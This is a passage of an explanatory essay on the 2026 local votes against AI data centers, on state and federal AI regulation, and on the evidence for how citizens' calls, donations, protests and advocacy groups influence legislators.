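Voters passed 27 ballot measures and defeated 13 that would have favored data centers, although the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote that they "passed over 40 ballot measures". Nine of the 40 results are not legally binding. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) reports that nearly 80% of voters in Joliet, Illinois, said the city council should not approve AI data centers. The council can still legally approve one.

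These towns are not a random sample of the country, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where a developer has proposed something and opponents have organized. Local restrictions in Ohio often won close to 80% of the vote, but a statewide poll in October found 57% in favor of legal restrictions and size caps, FOX 2 Detroit reports.

### Trenton, Ohio

Trenton's Issue 17 amends the city charter to ban data centers larger than 25 megawatts. The city claimed that the neighbors who proposed it had too few signatures, and the Ohio Supreme Court had to order a vote, according to WVXU's *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer's challenge* (2026).

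The Ohio Chamber of Commerce and the developer Prologis helped fund a campaign of ads and canvassing against the measure. WVXU's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026) reports that the city promised residents a 30% discount at the YMCA and a year without its general property tax if the data centers went ahead.

The local schools, which took no side, said revenue from Prologis's project would turn a deficit of over $20 million in 2031 into a small surplus. Prologis would pay them $940,000 at the start and $1.3 million a year during a 15-year tax break, according to WVXU's *Edgewood Schools says a Trenton data center would bring in millions* (2026). Five years of those payments total about $7.4 million, so the schools must either expect other income from the project or have overstated its effect.

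About 80% of voters in Trenton approved a ban on data centers. The ban blocks a plan to annex land for a 1,000-megawatt Amazon data center, but it may not stop a 250-megawatt one that Prologis is already building. Residents' lawyers asked the city to revoke that project's zoning certificate, and on November 12 Prologis sued the city in federal court. The company argues that the ban is unconstitutional and that the city cannot withdraw permission after Prologis has spent more than $42 million, according to WVXU's *Developer sues Trenton over voter-approved data center ban* (2026).

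The case depends partly on "vested rights", which let a developer finish a project under the rules that applied when it began. Nick Owens, a lawyer who helped ten Ohio campaigns, says in WCPO's *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts* that Prologis has done only site work and that Ohio courts haven't settled when a project this large gains these rights. A week after Prologis sued, the residents asked to join the case because they didn't trust the city to defend a ban it had opposed.

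### Janesville and Harwood

Janesville's measure requires a public vote on any project costing more than $450 million at a former General Motors site. It passed by 16,779 votes to 9,932, according to PJ Media's *GM Left Janesville, but Voters Want a Say in What Comes Next* (2026). No project was pending by then, because the city council had let its agreement with a data-center developer expire in June and had approved a 12-month moratorium in September.

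The abandoned plan was for 800 megawatts at a cost of $8 billion, according to Ballotpedia News (2026). At that price, the $450 million limit is equivalent to about 45 megawatts. Because the limit is in dollars, it also applies to large factories, and city staff warned that it could drive investors away.

The industry's side won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of roughly 800 people. A ballot measure there would have required public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects. About three-quarters of voters rejected it, although supporters had collected more than twice the required signatures in three days, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

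The mayor and the chamber of commerce opposed the measure, and its organizer, Michael Swartz, paid for the campaign himself. He complained that the town had worded the ballot question so badly that "even I would've voted no". But the measure may have failed mainly because Applied Digital was already building a data center in the town. A councilman warned that the company could take its land out of the town, which would have left residents living near the data center without the tax revenue from it.

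Money seems to have mattered less elsewhere. Data Center Resistance, a group that opposes data centers, claims that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1 nationwide (Mother Jones, *Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026). The group has a reason to exaggerate, but even if the ratio was 10 to 1, the industry got very little for its spending.

### What states can do

A developer banned by one town may move to the next, but a state's ban at least sends it to another state. States also control the grid, and in August 2026, Texas paused grid approvals for data centers. A company might avoid such a pause by building its own power plant, though this takes time and money.

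The three six-month moratoriums of November 3 were all in Maine. The state's legislature went further and voted to pause data-center construction until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill, MultiState reports. Oregon has paused some permits for new and expanded data centers, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

Ohio may hold the most important vote. The state already had 125 local moratoriums, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*. The campaign group Conserve Ohio wants to put a constitutional amendment on the 2027 ballot that would ban data centers above 25 megawatts statewide. It missed the 2026 ballot, which required 413,487 valid signatures by July 1. It has also asked lawmakers to consider a 12-month moratorium, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects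 in all 18 communities*. In a Bowling Green State University poll cited by Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban and 57% favored permanent caps. Support of 57% would be enough to pass the amendment, but it could shrink during an expensive statewide campaign.

Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Ohio after promising tougher oversight. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, wants an immediate moratorium on data centers until the state has stricter rules. Democrats won the Texas House but not the state Senate, so she would probably need Republican votes to pass a moratorium. She will have more direct influence over the grid, because Texas governors appoint the state's utility commissioners.

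### What the votes do to frontier AI

The Amazon site that Trenton blocked could have powered about 700,000 H100 chips, slightly more than the largest data center now operating. So a town can stop a project that matters to frontier AI, though the national effect is much smaller.

Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, refused four rezonings for a $6 billion data center. It would have drawn between 600 and 1,400 megawatts if it cost as much per megawatt as the data centers planned in Janesville and Port Washington. In Upper Sandusky, a ban in the city charter ended plans for a data center next to a 150-megawatt gas plant, though the city could change its charter again. Including the 1,000 megawatts in Trenton, these votes blocked roughly 2,000 megawatts.

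Developers have announced 38.9 gigawatts of projects in Texas alone, so the 2 gigawatts that voters blocked is about 5% of one state's plans and a smaller share of the country's. Even if the other November votes blocked another 2 gigawatts, the total would be small. The lasting effect is probably even smaller, because developers abandon many announced projects anyway and can move others. A month after the election, it was too early to know where the blocked projects would go.

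In Ohio, data center projects that already have permits will mostly continue, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). National Law Review cites early market commentary that finished and fully approved sites are becoming more valuable because new limits protect them from competition.

The local size limits, like the 20-megawatt limit in the national moratorium bill, still allow large training runs. Under the same assumptions, a 25-megawatt site could reach the Sanders–Casar threshold of 10^25 operations in about 16 days. A town that adopts this limit keeps out the largest buildings but does not prevent the training of powerful models.

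That was not the purpose of the measures anyway. They set limits in megawatts, acres, gallons and dollars. As in the national surveys, voters mostly objected to the buildings themselves. People in Ohio told WVXU that they feared higher electricity bills, noise, pollution, water use and secret deals between officials and developers. Jamil Davis, who organizes voters in northern Florida, told Mother Jones that utility bills and data centers came up almost every time he knocked on a door.

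### Can Washington overrule the states?

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, so Congress could preempt state rules on AI models, including the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote showed that many Republicans also want to protect their states' powers.

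President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft a federal law to replace them. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The government has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. The GUARDRAILS Act, a bill from House Democrats, would repeal the order, but Trump could veto the bill.

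The order also says that the proposed federal law should not override state rules on data-center infrastructure, apart from general changes to permitting. Even the administration's plan would leave most decisions about data-center buildings to states and towns. The bigger threat to a town's rules is its own state legislature, which in most states can override them.

Supporters of a single national rule argue that a model trained in one state is on sale in all fifty. If each state wrote its own definitions and audit requirements, companies would pay to prove the same thing repeatedly. Supporters also object that a large state could set policy for people who never elected its legislators. And because a catastrophe would harm people in other states too, they argue that the strictness of the rules should not depend on where a company builds its models.

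California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold for their duties at 10^26 operations, so the complaint about conflicting rules is currently weaker than it sounds. The states have also acted while Congress has not, and other legislatures can see how the Illinois audits work before copying them. If a weak federal law replaced the state laws, voters would lose their existing protections and get promises that a later administration might not enforce.

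A federal minimum that states may exceed, which most Democrats in Congress favor, would partly address both concerns. It would cover companies in states without rules, though firms would still face some differences between states. Because Trump can veto such a bill, people who want new binding rules on frontier models will probably have a better chance in their state legislature than in Congress until 2029.

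## What can citizens do besides voting?

State legislators seem to be the officials whom ordinary people can influence most easily between elections, and they are also the more likely source of new AI rules before 2029. In two experiments, a few emails or a few dozen phone calls changed how some legislators voted on a bill. The evidence on donations, protests and advocacy groups is thinner, and none of the experiments was about AI.

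### Calls and emails to state legislators

In 2011, a Michigan coalition was campaigning for a law requiring public schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, turned part of the campaign into an experiment by randomly choosing which legislators would get calls from constituents. A consulting firm phoned people in the chosen districts, read them a short description of the bill and offered to connect them immediately to their legislator's office. It aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls per legislator over two weeks. The other legislators got no calls from the campaign.

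*Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that legislators in the districts chosen for calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Sixty-five calls worked no better than 22, and the effect did not detectably depend on a legislator's party or on how close the last election had been. The smallest target was 22 calls, so the experiment doesn't show what one person calling alone would achieve.

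Bergan had tested emails in New Hampshire a few years earlier. Legislators received about three emails each, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay gives the effect as 20 percentage points in its main text and 12 in a footnote. Either figure is surprisingly large for three emails, but a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so three emails there are proportionally like 760 to a member of the US House. Bergan suspected that phone calls would work better than emails, because legislators tell pollsters that they pay more attention to calls and visits (*Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?*, Better Democracy NZ, 2009).

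Legislators may respond to a few messages because they know little about what their constituents want. To test this, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexico residents in 2008 about the governor's spending proposals and gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalyzed the data and found signs that the results also influenced legislators who did not receive them directly, perhaps because colleagues passed them on. He put the total effect at about twice the original estimate.

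A later attempt to inform legislators failed. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) invited 2,346 legislators to look up their constituents' opinions on a website. Only 11% looked in the first of two studies and 2.3% in the second, and those who did were no better at judging local opinion afterward. The New Mexico legislators didn't have to look anything up, and their results concerned proposals already before them, which may explain the difference. A group that polls a district on an AI bill should therefore probably deliver the results in person, shortly before the vote.

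### Why Congress is harder to move

The Michigan bill was an easy case because newspapers paid it little attention, the parties had no firm positions on it, and few other groups were campaigning. Bergan expects smaller effects on better-known and more divisive issues, and a pause on AI training is one of these.

Congress also receives far more mail. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, a typical member received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013 and may now receive 3,000. At 3,000 a week, twenty-two calls over two weeks would equal less than 0.4% of the messages a member receives in that time.

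Much of this mail consists of copies of the same letter. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* notes that a group can now produce 10,000 emails for about the price of 100, so legislators can no longer take a full inbox as proof that many people care. In its survey of state legislators, more messages had no effect when the issue was prominent and a negative effect when it was obscure. *Turning Out the Grassroots*, which draws on 21 interviews with environmental activists, lobbyists and legislative staff, also found that mass emails are modestly effective only in rare conditions and that phone calls and personal visits still matter.

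Campaign groups can get people to write to their representatives about a prominent issue. In the summer of 2019, the People's Vote campaign wanted Britain to hold a second referendum on leaving the European Union. *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, by Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, reports an experiment on 119,362 of its supporters whose members of Parliament (MPs) had not backed the idea. Of those who received an email asking them to write, 3.4% did so through the campaign's online tool, compared with 0.1% of those who received no email. The emails produced 3,344 extra messages to 346 MPs, or about ten each. The experiment did not measure whether any MP voted differently, and Parliament never approved a second referendum.

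### What a donation buys

People who give to campaigns get more attention from politicians. *Congressional Officials Grant Access to Individuals Because They Have Contributed to Campaigns*, by Kalla and Broockman, reports an experiment run with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In 2013 the group asked 191 House offices to meet about a dozen of its local members. All of these members had donated to political campaigns, but only a randomly chosen third of the offices learned this. The emails to those offices offered a meeting with "local campaign donors", and the rest said "local constituents".

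| Most senior person the group met | "Constituents" (127 offices) | "Donors" (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff | 0% | 4.7% |
| Legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| More junior staff | 37.8% | 29.7% |
| Nobody | 56.7% | 51.6% |

The donors were five times as likely to meet a member of Congress or a chief of staff, with eight meetings in 64 offices compared with three in 127. The exact ratio is uncertain with so few meetings, but chance would rarely produce so large a gap. The offices did not know how much anyone had given or to whom. Most of the attendees were small donors, according to the Scholars Strategy Network, so even modest gifts may be enough for a group to describe its members as donors.

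Kalla and Broockman did not test whether the meetings changed anyone's vote. In *Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying* (2015), Smith, a former Missouri state senator, found that contributions had no statistically significant effect on legislative outcomes, while contact from constituents had a substantial effect. But statistics on donations are hard to interpret because people tend to give to politicians who already agree with them.

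An ordinary donation is also tiny compared with organized money. The two main AI super PAC networks spent about $117 million on the 2026 elections, and matching that would take 1.17 million people giving $100 each. The same $100 matters more in a small campaign. If a local campaign against a data center has $5,000 for leaflets, $100 pays for one leaflet in fifty.

### Protests and the nuclear freeze

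A protest can show politicians how many people care about an issue and recruit people who keep working on it afterward. Its effect is hard to measure because the anger that leads people to protest also changes votes directly. Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013) addressed this problem by studying the rallies that the conservative Tea Party movement held across the United States on April 15, 2009. They compared places where rain kept people at home with places where it stayed dry. In the dry places, the local movement became stronger, Republicans won more votes in 2010, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each additional protester seems to have brought the Republicans more than one additional vote.

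The Tea Party had advantages that an AI movement lacks. Its supporters mostly belonged to one party, which was in opposition and about to do well in a midterm election. The rallies were also its first big national event and took place as new local groups were forming, so a fifth march in the same city would probably achieve less.

The nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s is a closer parallel. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst and doctoral student, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The Nation's *Freeze AI!* reports that activists put the idea on the ballot that year in three state Senate districts in Massachusetts and won 59% of the vote, although the same districts chose Ronald Reagan for president. Nearly all the later freeze measures passed, in votes that covered about a third of the American electorate.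 In 1982 an estimated 1 million people rallied for a freeze in New York.

The nuclear freeze movement did not achieve a freeze. The House passed a non-binding resolution for one in 1983, but the Senate rejected it, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept deploying new missiles. Reagan won 49 states in 1984. Three years later, he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The movement probably made arms control more attractive to Reagan, but Gorbachev's willingness to negotiate mattered at least as much.

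In early December 2026, Irreplaceable, a group that wants to halt all frontier AI development, launched a campaign modeled on the freeze and costing at least $1 million. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told CityNews that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. He also expects opposition to regulation to "break dramatically" once it weakens.

Irreplaceable's demand is as simple as Forsberg's, and voters can understand it without knowing what 10^25 operations are. But Forsberg thought her plan would be popular partly because it bound both superpowers. A halt by Congress would bind only the United States, so the campaign still needs an answer to the objection about China. The history of the freeze also suggests that such campaigns take time, since about three years passed between Forsberg's proposal and a non-binding vote in one chamber. At that pace, the House would vote on Irreplaceable's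 demand in late 2029.

### Groups that work on AI

Advocacy groups disagree about what to ask for. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, organizes volunteers and protests for an international pause. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants audits for all frontier developers. Asianet Newsable reports that ControlAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI all support the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Roll Call, the Alliance did not endorse the Sanders–Casar ban, and its chief executive has called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal with China. A volunteer who wants a limit on compute could therefore easily join a group working for something else.

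The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter, has tried to unite people who agree on little else. Its declaration of 34 principles has the support of Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck on the right and of the teachers' union and Public Citizen on the left, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. The declaration calls for labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. The institute also launched an $8 million advertising campaign in five states.

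Advocacy groups can document their activity much more easily than they can show that they changed a law. ControlAI briefs British parliamentarians individually and asks them to sign a statement in favor of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. By its own count, more than 100 had signed by December 2025. That is an achievement for a small organization, but a signature commits a politician to very little, and some signers may already have held these views.

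Experiments on lobbying give some reason to doubt that briefings change minds. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. In one, a disabled veteran met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list to explain bills that would help veterans, but they were no more likely to cosponsor the bills than legislators he had not briefed. When a nonpartisan legislative staffer gave the same information to other legislators, support rose by about 4 percentage points. The other three experiments, which relied on emails and letters, also found no effect. Lobbyists say their influence comes from relationships built over years, which an experiment with one or two contacts can't test.

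Groups also sometimes judge their own work. Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues cite a paper by Neil Carter and Mike Childs, which claims that a letter-writing campaign by Friends of the Earth, where Childs worked, was pivotal in passing Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008. The claim may well be true.

### Why people achieve more in a group

Most people don't know when a committee will vote or which of its members are undecided. A group can pay someone to find out and then ask constituents to call at the right moment. The Michigan callers had not planned to contact anyone, but did so because a firm phoned them, told them about the bill and connected the call.

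Camp and colleagues cite an experiment in which calls from an interest group's staff did not make legislators more supportive, while there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. A group therefore needs its members to make the calls that seem to work best, and it has to tell them when to call.

Good groups also treat their members as individuals. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) describes a study by Hahrie Han of a health care organization with 3,750 members. When the organization sent a standard email asking for a signature, 3.7% signed. The share rose to 8.9% when the email mentioned the member's past contact with the organization, and to 11% when it quoted the member's own answers to an earlier survey. In a test of phone invitations to an event, a call that mentioned members' past participation and asked for their advice brought in 11%, compared with 1.4% for the standard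 call.

### How to compare an hour of each

The table gives rough chances that one person's effort changes a decision. The first row uses the Michigan result. The third uses a study by the research center J-PAL of Colorado's 2014 election, in which a late call raised turnout by 1.2 percentage points among people callers had already reached once. The other inputs are guesses.

| Action | Assumptions | Chance | What it would change |
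|---|---|---|---|
| Call a state legislator | 22 callers raise support by 12 points; this legislator has a 4% chance of deciding the bill | 1 in 4,600 | A state AI bill in one chamber |
| Call a member of the US House | 1,000 callers raise support by 1 point; this member has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the law | 1 in 100 million | A national pause on training |
| Call voters for an hour in a close primary | 20 late calls to supporters of one candidate add 0.24 votes | 1 in 270 million | A national pause on training |
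| Attend a local hearing | 30 residents raise the chance of a refusal by 10 points | 1 in 300 | One data center |

A call to a member of Congress is worth about as much here as a vote in a close House race, and it takes less time. But if 1,000 calls have an effect of only a tenth of a percentage point, the chance that one call changes the outcome falls to 1 in a billion. *Writing Your Representatives* gives a higher estimate. It scales up the two state experiments and estimates that 19,000 messages have a 1% chance of changing the result of a vote in Congress, but it does not account for whether the president would sign the bill.

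On these assumptions, an hour of phoning for a candidate adds only a quarter of a vote. Door-to-door visits usually work better than calls, and volunteers in a primary can also persuade undecided voters. Volunteering is a better use of time for someone who likes the candidate's whole program.

Citizens have by far the best odds of success at the hearing, but success there has the smallest effect on frontier AI because the developer may build elsewhere. That hardly matters to someone who mainly fears noise or higher bills, but for someone who mainly fears human extinction, a state bill on frontier models is usually the better first priority.

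These chances are averages across all callers. The number of calls didn't matter in Michigan, so a 23rd call may have added almost nothing. Calls probably help most on bills that few people have heard of. Once a campaign has reached one legislator's office, its volunteers should move on to another district.

### What can go wrong

Frightening messages can make people more concerned but less likely to act. In an experiment that Magee describes, an environmental group emailed 101,451 people about climate change. Some versions added a paragraph about the threat to the reader's food or health, which made people more concerned but cut the number who signed a petition by 15% and 13%. AI campaigns that focus mostly on extinction could have the same problem, although nobody seems to have tested this.

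Support from the wrong messenger can also hurt. Arceneaux and Kolodny (2006) found that an advocacy group's canvassing backfired among Republicans who agreed with the group on the issue. Magee reports a related experiment on the false rumor that President Obama's health law would create "death panels". Support for the law was 51% among people who had not read the rumor and 42% among those who had. A correction from a Republican raised it to 48%, while one from a Democrat lowered it to 37%. If the same is true of AI policy, Bannon is a better choice than Sanders to urge a Republican senator's voters to act.

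Another danger is that a group's donors decide what it asks for. A group like Public First Action, which got half its money from Anthropic, can sincerely campaign for audits and still never support a cap that would stop its donor's training runs. Members can check whether a group has ever backed a rule that its main funders opposed.

They can't check this if the donors are secret. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that Irreplaceable names no donors on its website and pays organizers $2,000 a week, and it quotes a skeptic who calls the campaign fake grassroots activism. Protos is hostile to the group, and paying organizers does not make the people they recruit insincere. But secrecy about money makes the accusation harder to answer and could give a senator an excuse to ignore the calls.

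Finally, a successful campaign may pass a bad bill. Earlier in 2011, Michigan's state senate had passed a different anti-bullying bill, which was criticized for exempting certain behavior from its definition of bullying. Anyone who had demanded only "an anti-bullying law" would have helped that version too. The AI bills have similar problems. For example, a person who calls to support the data-center moratorium also supports its ban on selling chips to allies, unless they say otherwise.

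An office that only counts calls for and against a bill won't record the changes a caller wants, so someone who wants different wording should write a personal letter or ask for a meeting while legislators are still drafting. For example, constituents of Lori Trahan in Massachusetts and Jay Obernolte in California had a better chance of changing the FRONTIER Act in early December, while the two representatives were still negotiating it, than they will on the day of the vote.
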